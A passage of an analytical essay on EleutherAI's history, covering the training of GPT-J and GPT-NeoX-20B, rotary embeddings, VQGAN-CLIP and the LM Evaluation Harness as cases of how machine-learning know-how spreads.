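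The GPT-J page on Hugging Face compares these models with GPT-3 models of similar size on several standard tests. In LAMBADA the model supplies the last word of a passage, in HellaSwag it picks the most plausible continuation, and in Winogrande it works out what a pronoun refers to.

| Model | Weights (billions) | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 | 57.2% | 48.9% | 55.0% |
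| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 63.6% | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | 62.2% | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3 | 2.7 | 67.1% | 62.8% | 62.3% |
| GPT-J | 6 | 69.7% | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 70.3% | 67.4% | 64.5% |

The larger GPT-Neo scored five to seven points below its GPT-3 counterpart. A few months later, GPT-J scored about one point below its own counterpart on two tests and slightly above it on the third. OpenAI measured the GPT-3 scores itself, and small differences in procedure can affect scores, but probably not enough to account for the narrower gap. Extra computing power does not explain it either, because GPT-J used about a quarter more than the matching GPT-3 model, while GPT-Neo had used about 40 per cent more than its counterpart and still scored lower.

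Somebody had clearly become better at training models, but perhaps not the group as a whole. Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki did most of the work on GPT-J, and it is unclear how much they knew before they joined. They used rotary embeddings, a new way of representing word order, which members had discussed and tested on the server.

### GPT-NeoX-20B and the CoreWeave cluster

In January 2021, CoreWeave agreed to supply EleutherAI with enough GPUs, the graphics chips that most laboratories use for training, to build a model the size of GPT-3. Instead of paying, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, publish the model's weights and try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run.

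Changing chips meant writing a third codebase, GPT-NeoX. Members built it on two public libraries, Megatron from the chipmaker Nvidia and DeepSpeed from Microsoft, so they got much of the know-how about splitting models from code written by professional engineers. They still had to fit that code to their own twelve servers, each with eight A100 chips. The best arrangement they found divided the model's layers into four groups and split each layer in two, so that one copy of the model filled the eight chips of one server. Twelve copies processed different text in parallel. This kept the heaviest traffic between chips inside each server. Each chip sustained 117 trillion operations a second, more than a third of its rated maximum.

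The servers communicated over InfiniBand, a fast type of network that the members had not used before, and the first results were poor. According to EleutherAI, the members spent two full weeks on trial and error, repeatedly changing the software environment and running small speed tests, before they were satisfied. Anyone can copy their final settings, but another cluster will need different ones, and the useful skill is knowing what to measure when the network is slow.

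An error in the paper shows how much a reader needs to know already. Black and colleagues give the learning rate as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵ in the main text, but the full settings in the appendix list it as 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, ten times higher. The appendix must be right, because they chose a value between the rates of OpenAI's 13- and 175-billion-parameter models, and only the higher figure falls in that range. Someone who copied the settings file would use the right rate, and an experienced engineer would notice that the number in the text was too small. A beginner working from the text alone would train the model far too slowly and might never find out why.

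### Mistakes during and after the run

Most training runs keep only some of their checkpoints. EleutherAI wanted to keep them all so that researchers could study how the model developed, but its members thought about storage only after training had started. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper promises a checkpoint for every 1,000 of the 150,000 training steps. At 40 gigabytes each, the weights alone would take up six terabytes. The run crashed each time the disk filled up. These crashes are weak evidence of learning, because members understood the problem after the first one. They lacked a person whose job was to watch the disk, since they all worked on the model in their spare time.

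Another mistake concerned the model's design, which they had meant to copy from GPT-J. In each layer, the model normalises its internal numbers, *x*, with a step called a layer norm (LN), and passes the result to two components, attention (Attn) and a feed-forward network (FF). GPT-J uses the same layer norm for both:

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₁(x))

GPT-NeoX-20B, by accident, has a separate one for each:

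x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x))

By the time anyone noticed, the run was too far along to restart. Small experiments later found no difference in performance. Wang, who had written GPT-J's code, was on the same server and co-wrote the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, and the code was public. A detail was still lost because nobody thought to ask about it. This is the ordinary form of relational tacit knowledge, and working in the same office might not have helped.

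The third mistake was a bug that lowered the first published scores. GPT-NeoX-20B had been split into pieces, or shards, for training, and members wrote code to merge them so that people could run the model on fewer chips. The bug in this code made the merged model worse, so EleutherAI's first announcement reported that it did worse on standard language tests, including LAMBADA and HellaSwag, than a 13-billion-weight model from Facebook's FairSeq project. Members eventually found the bug and used the unmerged model for every score in the paper, but a year later people were still asking them why the model had done poorly.

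EleutherAI's 2023 retrospective calls the original claim untrue, but this is only half right. In the corrected scores that Black and colleagues published, GPT-NeoX-20B beats the FairSeq model on LAMBADA, 72.0 to 70.9 per cent, and still loses on HellaSwag, 53.5 to 55.4. Over 32 evaluations it won 22, lost four and was too close to call on six. Black and colleagues first blamed the HellaSwag result on the large amount of code and other non-prose text in the Pile, but then saw that the model did well on LAMBADA, a very similar test, and found the result "largely inexplicable".

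Finding the merging bug took skill, because a disappointing score does not by itself point to a bug. In a February 2022 draft of the paper, Black and colleagues suggested that their model might do poorly on ordinary prose because of the way they divided text into tokens, duplicates in the data or badly chosen settings. These explanations were plausible enough that the team could easily have stopped looking.

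OpenAI had no 20-billion-parameter model, but its 13-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than GPT-NeoX-20B, with 72.5 per cent against 72.0 on LAMBADA and 67.9 against 66.1 on Winogrande. The test procedures were not identical, but EleutherAI's model should have scored higher because it was larger and was trained with more than twice as much computation. Its developers did not have the resources to try different settings at full size. They used the batch size from OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model because it made training faster, and later suspected that it was too large for theirs. In the February draft of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, they called much of large-model training "effectively a folk art", known only to staff at a few companies. They had just trained such a model, but evidently did not feel that they had mastered the process.

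### Training past one epoch

By 2021, most groups trained language models for a single epoch, or one pass through the training data, partly because of Komatsuzaki's 2019 paper *One Epoch Is All You Need*. Komatsuzaki later helped build GPT-J. Researchers worry that a model will memorise text it is trained on more than once. They check for this with validation text, which they keep out of training. If the model is memorising, its loss on the training text keeps falling while its validation loss stops falling or rises.

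EleutherAI had planned to release GPT-NeoX-20B at the end of 2021. Members thought the loss curves looked "weird", because the model was improving faster than they expected. When they reached the end of the Pile, after about 300 billion tokens, they started a second pass to see what would happen. The validation loss kept falling, so they let the run continue until late January.

The retrospective puts the total at 400 billion tokens. The paper gives a batch of 1,538 passages of 2,048 tokens each, and 150,000 steps:

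1,538 × 2,048 × 150,000 ≈ 472 billion tokens

The paper's figure is more likely to be right. It matches the printed settings, in which the learning rate reaches its minimum at step 150,000, and the paper dates from much closer to the training run. The retrospective's figure may come from a mix-up with GPT-J's run, which used 402 billion tokens.

The number of training tokens matters because EleutherAI says that it built, "completely by happenstance", the first model to meet a standard that DeepMind published a few months after the run. Researchers at DeepMind estimated in the Chinchilla paper that a given amount of computation produces the best model with about 20 training tokens for each weight. With 400 billion tokens, the ratio for GPT-NeoX-20B is exactly 20.

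| Model | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion weights) | 300 | 1.7 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | about 420 | about 155 |
| GPT-J | 402 | 66 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 472 | 24 |

The figure for GPT-Neo is estimated from its training computation, assuming six operations per weight per token. The true ratio for GPT-NeoX-20B is still close to the recommended one. Judging from the table, though, both earlier models were probably trained on parts of the Pile more than once, which would make GPT-NeoX-20B's second epoch less of a departure than it sounds.

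The loss may also have kept falling for the simpler reason that the learning rate was still coming down, which normally lowers the loss. One pass through the Pile takes about 95,000 steps, so if the team had used the printed schedule from the start, the learning rate would still have been more than a third of its peak when the second pass began.

Members were watching closely enough to notice something unexpected, and were willing to drop a rule that one of them had helped to establish. This is a good example of the judgement that papers rarely teach. But DeepMind, not EleutherAI, worked out what the curve meant, by training more than 400 models, which EleutherAI could not have afforded.

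### What people brought and what they learned

Leahy brought TPUs and some experience with GPT-2. The effect of the TPUs is easier to trace, since they gave the group something to train on when it had no other hardware. The GPT-2 experience probably helped too, but according to the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, Leahy's contribution to that project was to the section on alignment.

Wes Brown's contribution was more technical. Brown already knew high-performance computing when GPT-Neo came out, and tried the 2.7-billion-parameter model while looking for a program to write stories with. This led to work on NovelAI, a commercial story-writing service that used EleutherAI's models, and then to an invitation to help with CoreWeave's InfiniBand. The group gained an expert because it had published a model that Brown wanted to use. The paper thanks Brown for technical support and four CoreWeave employees for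 the infrastructure, but it is impossible to tell how much they contributed to the two weeks' progress on the network.

Eric Hallahan is the best example of someone who learned on the server. Hallahan, an undergraduate at Pennsylvania State University, began by reading the channels in early 2021 and was helping to develop GPT-NeoX within about five months. The paper lists Hallahan as one of its three lead authors and one of the five people who built the training infrastructure. Shivanshu Purohit also started as an observer, in August 2020, and helped to evaluate GPT-NeoX-20B before working on later models. A list of contributions does not show what each person could have done alone. Hallahan may have learned a lot of programming at university, but a degree course was very unlikely to cover training a model on 96 chips. Charles Foster, another member, wrote in 2021 that most of the people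 involved had never met.

Collins could accept nearly all of this. In later accounts of the TEA laser, the inventor is an exception to the rule about visiting a laboratory, because the first person to build one has nobody to learn from. Members who used trial and error to work out Mesh TensorFlow or the right way to split a model were closer to inventors than to pupils, so their success is little evidence of whether people can pass on skill through text. Hallahan and Purohit are stronger evidence against the rule because they joined people who already knew more than they did, but there are only a few such cases.

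The skill was also unevenly spread. Black, the lead developer, worked on the infrastructure, the scaling experiments, the word-order method, the tokeniser and the evaluations. Black also co-founded Conjecture, which launched the month after the release.

### Why no 175-billion-weight model followed

EleutherAI set out to match GPT-3 but stopped at GPT-NeoX-20B, which is about a ninth of the size. The arithmetic strongly suggests that it lacked chips rather than skill.

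Training the full GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. EleutherAI's 96 chips would have needed at least ten months of nonstop running to do the same at the speed they reached. GPT-NeoX-20B took 1,830 hours, or 76 days, to train. Training a copy of GPT-3 in that time would have required about 400 such chips. By the standard of the Chinchilla paper, GPT-3 was badly undertrained, and a model of its size should be trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. That would have taken the same 96 chips more than ten years.

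The group's account is consistent with this. In July 2021 it reported that its code could scale to 175 billion weights and beyond, and that it was waiting for hardware during a worldwide GPU shortage. EleutherAI's *announcing 20B* (2022) also mentions months of delayed shipments and "aggressively boring debugging". In 2022, BigScience trained BLOOM, a model slightly larger than GPT-3, on a French public supercomputer with help from some EleutherAI members.

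However, EleutherAI never tested the claim that its code could handle 175 billion weights, and working code would not have guaranteed a finished run. Runs on many more chips break down more often, and the team might have struggled to keep one going for most of a year, given that it had forgotten to empty a disk. Scaling, testing and evaluation for GPT-NeoX-20B used the equivalent of another 920 hours on the cluster, half as much as the training itself, which gives some idea of the overhead.

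Black and colleagues argued that the most valuable thing anyone had learned from GPT-3 was that such a model was possible at all. They thought the details of building one mattered less, since many organisations had managed it within two years, and they did not think a lack of know-how was what held other groups back. This seems to conflict with their remark about folk art in the same draft, but both can be true. By 2022, public code and papers were enough for a determined group to build a large model that worked, but getting the best result out of a given number of chips took unwritten knowledge that EleutherAI only partly had.

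### Models since 2022

EleutherAI has stopped trying to build the largest open model and now trains small models to study questions about data. In June 2025, it announced the first version of the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. With researchers from several other institutions, it trained two models on this text, each with 7 billion weights, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of the same size, which suggests that developers don't need unlicensed text at this scale.

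The other main project of 2025, *Deep Ignorance*, was a collaboration with the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject and resisted learning it through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Researchers could not run this experiment on a company's finished model, because it requires control of the training data from the start. By May 2026, the newest item on EleutherAI's front page was a retrospective on its summer research programme.

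Kimi K2, a leading open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, took about 35 times as much computation to train as the larger Common Pile model. It has about a trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion for any one token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are more capable still. The larger Common Pile model took only about one and a half times as much computation as GPT-NeoX-20B had three years earlier.

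## Two techniques that spread through the server: rotary embeddings and VQGAN-CLIP

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B both represent word order with rotary embeddings, a method developed outside EleutherAI. Jianlin Su published it in Chinese on a blog in March 2021, and members of the EleutherAI server read the posts, tested the method and wrote about it in English. That same spring one of them, Katherine Crowson, found a way to make pictures from text by combining two existing models, VQGAN and CLIP. Thousands of people, many of whom did not think of themselves as programmers, learned to use it. Su had described rotary embeddings in full before EleutherAI took them up, whereas much of the skill of making good pictures developed only after Crowson shared her code.

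### Why a transformer needs position information

All the language models described so far are transformers, a type of network built around attention. For each token, the network computes a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. To determine how much one token draws on another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, number by number, and adds up the results. This sum, the dot product, is the pair's score.

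This calculation ignores the tokens' positions. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so the scores between those words would be the same. The survey *Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that transformers lack the recurrent and convolutional parts that give other networks information about word order, so designers have to add it.

The original transformer of 2017 added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the numbers representing each token. GPT-3 learned a separate list of numbers for every position. Both methods encode absolute positions, such as fifth or nine-hundredth, but the distance between two tokens usually matters more. Google's T5 model added a learned amount to each attention score according to that distance. This requires a table of scores for every pair of tokens, which some faster kinds of attention never build.

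### The rotation

In *Transformer Upgrade Path*, Jianlin Su (2021) looked for a way to change each query and key using only its own position, so that the score between them would still depend on their positions only through the distance between them.

The method is easiest to follow for two coordinates. Treat a pair of numbers from the query, (q₀, q₁), as one complex number, q = q₀ + iq₁, which is a point in a plane. Do the same for the key. If k̄ is k with the sign of its imaginary part reversed, the dot product of the two pairs is the real part of q times k̄:

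Re(q k̄) = q₀k₀ + q₁k₁

Multiplying a complex number by e^(iφ) rotates it by the angle φ around the origin and leaves its length alone. Su rotates a query at position m by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, where θ is a fixed angle. The query becomes q e^(imθ) and the key becomes k e^(inθ). Reversing the sign of the key's imaginary part also reverses its rotation, so the score is

Re(q e^(imθ) · k̄ e^(−inθ)) = Re(q k̄ e^(i(m−n)θ))

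and m and n appear only as their difference.

For example, take θ = 30°, a query of (2, 0) and a key of (1, 0):

| Query position | Key position | Gap | Rotated query | Rotated key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | (0, 2) | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | (−1.73, −1) | (−0.87, 0.5) | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | (−1, 1.73) | (0.87, 0.5) | 0 |

Positions 3 and 1 give the same score as positions 7 and 5, although the rotated numbers look quite different.

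Su derived the rotation from the requirement. A query and a key at the same position must give the same score wherever that position is, so their lengths can stay fixed. Moving both by one token must not change the angle between them, so each step must add the same angle.

A single pair of coordinates isn't enough, because at 30° a step, a gap of 14 looks the same as a gap of 2. Real models use many pairs and rotate each at its own speed, with θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d), where d is the number of rotated coordinates and i counts the pairs from zero. In GPT-J, d is 64, so the fastest pair comes full circle after about six tokens and the slowest after about 47,000. Su took these speeds from the 2017 design. He also tried letting training adjust them, found that they hardly moved, and went back to fixed values. Papers often leave out small negative results like this one, but Su included it in a blog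 post.

### From a Chinese blog to GPT-J

Su released code with the post but had only modest evidence that the method was better. On a Chinese test of matching similar legal cases, a model with rotary embeddings scored 68.29 per cent when it read up to 512 tokens, against 68.10 for the same kind of model with ordinary position embeddings. Its score rose to 69.79 when it could read 1,024 tokens. Su knew of no other Chinese task that suited long texts. Someone planning to train an English model for a month would have wanted more evidence.

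EleutherAI members had read the posts by 18 April. *RoFormer* (Su et al., 2021), a preprint released that month, set out the method, and eight members explained it in *Rotary Embeddings*, a post on EleutherAI's blog. Many of them had been confused at first about how it differed from the sine and cosine embeddings of 2017, so they knew to answer that question for readers. The older method adds a number to each coordinate separately, while Su's multiplies the coordinates and mixes them in pairs.

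They also knew that few published improvements to the transformer work well in other people's code, so they tried this one in two separate programs, GPT-NeoX and the JAX program that Ben Wang had written for Google's chips. They trained otherwise similar models with three kinds of position information and compared the loss on validation text, where lower is better:

| Position method | About 125 million weights, web text | About 1.4 billion weights, the Pile |
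|---|---|---|
| Learned positions, as in GPT-3 | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| Learned distances, as in T5 | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| Rotary embeddings | 2.759 | 2.173 |

Rotary embeddings lowered the loss relative to GPT-3's method by four to six times as much as T5's method did. The larger model also learned about 30 per cent faster with rotary embeddings than with GPT-3's method. After some optimisation, the rotations added only 1 to 3 per cent to the running time. Members also saw a large improvement in the Performer, a kind of attention that needs less computation than full attention, though it still performed worse.

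The runs were short, with the larger models trained on about 8 billion tokens, 2 per cent of the number later used for GPT-J. Members reported one figure for each method and did not repeat the runs. But the methods ranked in the same order in two programs, on two datasets and at two very different model sizes, so a bug in one program is unlikely to explain the ranking.

Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released GPT-J in June. Since it took about a month to train, they must have chosen rotary embeddings within roughly six weeks of Su's post. They also changed the method. Su rotated all the coordinates in each attention head (one of several units in a layer that compute scores side by side), but GPT-J rotates only 64 of the 256, according to Hugging Face. *GPT-NeoX-20B* also reports rotating a quarter of the coordinates, because early experiments suggested that this gave the best balance of quality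 and speed. It cites "positive prior experiences" as the reason for using rotary embeddings at all. Readers could look up the earlier tests behind that phrase, whereas in most papers they would have to take it on trust.

### What the server added

Su's formula and code were already public, so EleutherAI did not have to work out an undisclosed method. Translation probably helped least, because equations and code need little of it and Su's preprint was in English. The independent trials mattered more because they tested the method on the kind of model that English-speaking developers were building.

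The server also gave members a place to agree that the method was worth using. They promoted it so eagerly that Stella Biderman joked in a 2021 tweet about how much EleutherAI hyped it. Phang and colleagues cite the tweet as an example of how members recorded their findings. Members did not need to trust Su, whom they knew through blog posts, because they could run the method and watch the loss. Collins and colleagues would expect judgements about which results to believe to depend on personal contact. Rotary embeddings were like the TEA laser in this respect, since anyone with the equipment could see whether they worked.

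The code conveyed the technique more reliably than the explanation did. One line of the derivation on EleutherAI's blog swaps the signs of two terms, which are correct in Su's version. The error does not affect the conclusion, and somebody who copied the code would never have noticed it.

The GPT-NeoX version of the code pairs each coordinate in the first half of the list with one in the second half, while Wang's version pairs neighbours. Either works if a model uses it from the start of training. But if someone loads weights trained with one version into a program that uses the other, the model will run without an error message and perform badly. The members published both versions in the same post and warned readers about another difference in how the two programs arrange their data, but they did not mention this one, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to them.

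Large companies soon used rotary embeddings too. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of transformers, lists them as a feature of PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights that Google announced in April 2022. EleutherAI's *Extending the RoPE* covers later techniques for extending them to longer texts. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls them a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data. EleutherAI's contribution to their adoption is hard to estimate, because engineers at Google could have read Su's preprint and run their own tests.

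### Parallel layers

The credit is clearer for another feature of GPT-J. In an ordinary transformer layer, attention runs first and the feed-forward network processes the result. GPT-J gives both components the same input and adds their outputs. The feed-forward network therefore can't use attention's output from the same layer, but this design reduces communication between chips when engineers split a layer across several of them. Each chip holds only part of each component's output, and the chips must exchange these parts and add them up. The ordinary design requires two such exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In GPT-J, each chip can first add its own parts together, so one exchange in each pass is enough. In Wang's program this raised training speed by 15 per cent, and the loss early in training looked much the same.

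In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Google researchers adopted the design for an image model and credited Wang and Komatsuzaki. They reported that PaLM had also used it, and that it made the largest PaLM model 15 per cent faster to train without making the model worse.

GPT-J had no formal paper, so when Black and colleagues described GPT-NeoX-20B, they compared it with GPT-3, even though GPT-J was much closer to their design. An idea from a volunteer project reached one of the world's best-equipped laboratories, probably through a blog post and public code. The people who picked it up were already experts at training large models. This fits Collins's view that written sources work well enough between people who share the underlying skill.

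### How CLIP steers an image generator

Crowson's technique used two models that other people had trained. CLIP, which OpenAI released in early 2021, was trained on pictures from the internet and their captions. It turns a picture into one list of numbers and a text into another, and the two lists are similar when the text suits the picture, but it cannot generate pictures. VQGAN can turn a grid of numbers into a detailed picture, but it does not take text as input.

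Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, describe how to combine them:

1. The program fills VQGAN's grid with random numbers, and VQGAN turns them into a picture.
2. The program makes many altered copies of the picture by cropping, flipping and recolouring it and adding noise.
3. CLIP measures how far each copy is from the user's text, or prompt, and the program averages the distances.
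4. The program calculates how each number in VQGAN's grid should change to reduce the average, and changes it a little.
5. It repeats this, 400 times in the experiments for the paper.

The altered copies matter because the corrections from a single picture are erratic. Pictures still tended to have patches of unwanted texture, so Daniel Kornis added a penalty for large numbers in the grid. The program then minimises

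L = L_CLIP + α · (1/N) · Σzᵢ²

where L_CLIP is the average distance from the prompt, the zᵢ are the N numbers in the grid, and α sets the strength of the penalty. To edit an existing picture, a user starts with that picture instead of random numbers.

VQGAN-CLIP doesn't change either model's weights, so it needs no training. Training a reduced version of GLIDE, OpenAI's text-to-image model, took the equivalent of about 19,200 hours on one V100, a powerful graphics chip. But VQGAN-CLIP takes longer to make each picture, about 188 seconds on a V100 compared with 10 for GLIDE. Crowson and colleagues also wrote that a picture takes less than three minutes on Google's free service, but they measured nearly 16 minutes on the older chip that they said free users could easily get.

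The researchers asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched twelve prompts. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, and the best of its rivals, a version of GLIDE, averaged 3.3. Each rival's picture was the best of five attempts, while VQGAN-CLIP's was its first. However, the rivals were smaller public models, because OpenAI had refused access to the full versions. The researchers also chose the prompts, drawing on their experience with such models, so the ratings may partly measure their skill at writing prompts.

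Ryan Murdock developed a very similar technique at about the same time that spring but did not release it, so others could copy only Crowson's version. Murdock later declined an invitation to be a co-author.

### Shared notebooks

VQGAN-CLIP became public in April 2021 and spread largely as a Google Colab notebook, a web page with blocks of code between written notes. Anyone with a Google account can run the code on Google's computers and save and edit their own copy. In the supplement to their paper, Crowson and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority of people who built on the method worked in notebooks. Many did not see themselves as developers, and many had no suitable graphics chip.

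A programmer known as nerdyrodent released a version of VQGAN-CLIP that people could run on their own machines, and noted that it began as a notebook derived from Crowson's. Others made larger changes. Some drew with curved strokes instead of using VQGAN, and some replaced the text prompt with sound.

A notebook includes the installation commands and the settings that worked for its author, so it avoids the problem EleutherAI had with Megatron-11B, whose published code would not run. But a user can get good pictures without understanding the method, so running the notebook, like running a borrowed training script, shows very little about what a person has learned. Adapting the method to take sound instead of text shows much more, although the people who did that were mostly researchers and may have needed little teaching.

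### Learning to write prompts

Most users changed the prompt, looked at the picture and tried again, without altering the method itself. They could easily learn from each other's attempts on the server, where a member called BoneAmputee ran a bot that made a picture for anyone who typed a request in its channel. By July 2021 the bot had made more than 35,000 pictures, and other members could see the exact words and settings behind each one, including the failures.

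The best-known discovery was the "unreal engine" trick. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and people who post pictures made with it, which tend to be polished, often mention it in the caption. Members had noticed that adding "3d render" to a prompt improved the result, and one of them, jbuster, reasoned that adding "unreal engine" should look great too. According to EleutherAI, jbuster's picture of an angel of the sea was the first made with the trick, and members soon found that it could vastly improve their own pictures.

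This was real learning, because jbuster worked out something new from what had already succeeded. It also shows how briefly some know-how stays tacit. Nobody could have written the trick down before someone tried it, because it depended on an accident of CLIP's training data that its makers had no reason to list. Once jbuster posted it, anybody could use it by typing two words. It would have been harder to explain in a message how to choose among twenty decent pictures or when to give up on a prompt.

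### Six days in July

On 19 July 2021, OpenAI released several diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. It had trained them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI was willing to release them only because it believed they could not produce anything outside those categories. By 25 July, Crowson had written a program that used CLIP to steer the process towards a prompt, so that people could ask for almost anything.

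OpenAI had made both CLIP and the diffusion models, so its staff had enough information about both. But Crowson had spent months steering one generator with CLIP and could probably see at once that the same approach might work on another. This is good evidence that a person builds up skill through practice, but weaker evidence that skill passes between people, because Crowson made both programs.

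### A late paper, and why image research moved

Crowson and colleagues released their VQGAN-CLIP paper in April 2022, a year after they released the method. By then, more than a dozen commercial apps offered it, and people had used it over 10 million times on a handful of websites. Early users could not have learned the method from the paper, so almost all their knowledge of it must have come from notebooks, posts and one another's pictures. This makes VQGAN-CLIP an unusually clear example of a technique spreading without a journal article.

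When most of the image researchers went to Stability AI soon afterwards, their work gradually moved away from the server. Wang's departure for OpenAI did not have the same effect on rotary embeddings, because any programmer could go on using the method by copying a few lines of code.

The notebooks stayed online as well, but they aged much faster. In early 2022, members saw three new image models in one week, each clearly better than the last. A trick that depended on CLIP's captions might do little for a model trained on other data, so anyone who wanted to stay good at making pictures had to keep watching the people trying out new models. Most of those people were now elsewhere. Collins similarly describes collective tacit knowledge as something people lose when they lose touch with the group. This group, however, had formed online and kept in touch by posting pictures and prompts.

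Watching a chat channel was a good way to learn prompting because nearly everything that mattered was on the screen. A visitor to the bot's channel could copy every word of a prompt without knowing which ones mattered, just as a visitor to a laser laboratory could copy the position of a capacitor that nobody had thought to describe. Other parts of the craft were less visible. Many users stopped the program halfway, painted over the parts of the picture they disliked and restarted it from the altered version. They did this in their own notebooks and image editors, so other people saw the result only if the user posted it.

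## The Evaluation Harness: putting unwritten test procedures into shared code

A test score does not show how the test was run. A developer may report that a language model scored 64 per cent, but rarely gives the exact text the model received or the rule for deciding which answer it had chosen. EleutherAI responded with the LM Evaluation Harness, a free program that combines a large collection of tests with instructions for running each one.

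### How a language model takes a multiple-choice test

One of the most widely used tests is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in 2020. It covers 57 subjects, including law, US history and elementary mathematics. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25 per cent.

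A person would simply mark an answer. A language model produces a probability for every token that could come next, and the tester has to turn those probabilities into a choice. One method is to list the options after the question, end with "Answer:", and compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Another is to compare the probabilities of the full answers. If an answer has several tokens, the tester multiplies their probabilities together, each calculated from the question and the earlier part of the answer. In practice, programs add logarithms, which gives the same ranking:

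log P(answer | question) = Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

Suppose the question is "What mainly causes the tides?" and a model gives these invented probabilities:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the full answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. Wind | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| B. The Moon | 0.26 | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 |
| C. Earthquakes | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| D. Rain | 0.20 | 0.02 |

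The letter method selects wind, which is wrong, while the full-answer method selects the Moon, which is right. A model like this has learned to connect tides with the Moon but is bad at naming an answer by its letter.

An answer's length also affects its score. If option B had read "The Moon's gravity", it would have had two more tokens. If those had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the total would drop to 0.036, and "Wind" would score higher. Testers can correct for this by dividing each logarithm by the number of tokens. The longer answer then gets −3.32 ÷ 4 = −0.83, against −2.53 for "Wind", so the model is right again. Some testers divide by the number of bytes (roughly, the number of characters) instead, because different models split the same text into different tokens.

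The tester also has to word the prompt and decide how many solved examples to put before the question, usually five for MMLU. The choice of examples can change the score, and so can a stray space. The tester must then choose whether to average over all MMLU questions or over the 57 subjects, and the two results differ by several points.

### How much the choices matter

After releasing GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI reported that scoring full answers instead of answer letters on MMLU improved results about as much as increasing a model's size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. A reader who didn't know which method a developer had used could therefore mistake a change in scoring for a 26-fold increase in size.

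The effect does not always go in that direction. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tested five models both ways on MMLU and on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. They gave no solved examples. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | ARC, full answer | ARC, letter | MMLU, full answer | MMLU, letter |
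|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 24.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 |

The two weakest models did better with full answers, and the two strongest did much better with letters. EleutherAI's finding was probably typical of models from 2022, many of which had not learned to answer by letter. GPT-NeoX-20B gained only three points on MMLU here, so the size of the effect must depend on the other choices as well.

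On the easier part of ARC, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4 per cent with full answers and 26.5 per cent with letters, which is about what guessing would give. Biderman and colleagues point out that if letters had been the convention when GPT-3 appeared, EleutherAI might have decided that the Pile was worthless and wasted a lot of work and computing time on the wrong problem. The worry was realistic, since EleutherAI's members had already looked for faults in their data when a bug in merging the model's pieces lowered the model's scores.

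### The leaderboard dispute of 2023

Hugging Face used the harness to run its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. In 2023, users noticed that LLaMA, Meta's language model, scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how its staff traced the difference to three programs that were all supposed to run MMLU.

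Meta had adapted the Berkeley team's original code, which compares the probabilities of the four letters. Stanford's program, HELM, checks whether the model's most probable next token is the correct letter, so a model that produces some other word gets no credit. The harness compared the probabilities of full answers, each with its letter in front. The prompts also differed slightly. The harness left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices".

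| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B ranked third of these four models with the first two programs but first with the harness. Users also reported that the harness tokenized LLaMA's text incorrectly, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap.

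Hugging Face noted that this could mislead someone trying to replicate LLaMA. A researcher who had rebuilt the 65-billion-parameter model perfectly, tested it with the harness and compared the result with Meta's paper would have concluded that the training had failed, whereas the builders of the TEA laser could tell when they had succeeded.

The staff solved the puzzle by reading the three programs side by side and asking people who had worked on LLaMA and Falcon. Before they had finished writing about it, a volunteer known as ollmer had led an update to make the harness match the Berkeley code. Nobody needed to visit Meta, but it helped that the LLaMA team answered questions and that a surprising score had prompted people to look for a problem.

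### What a task file fixes

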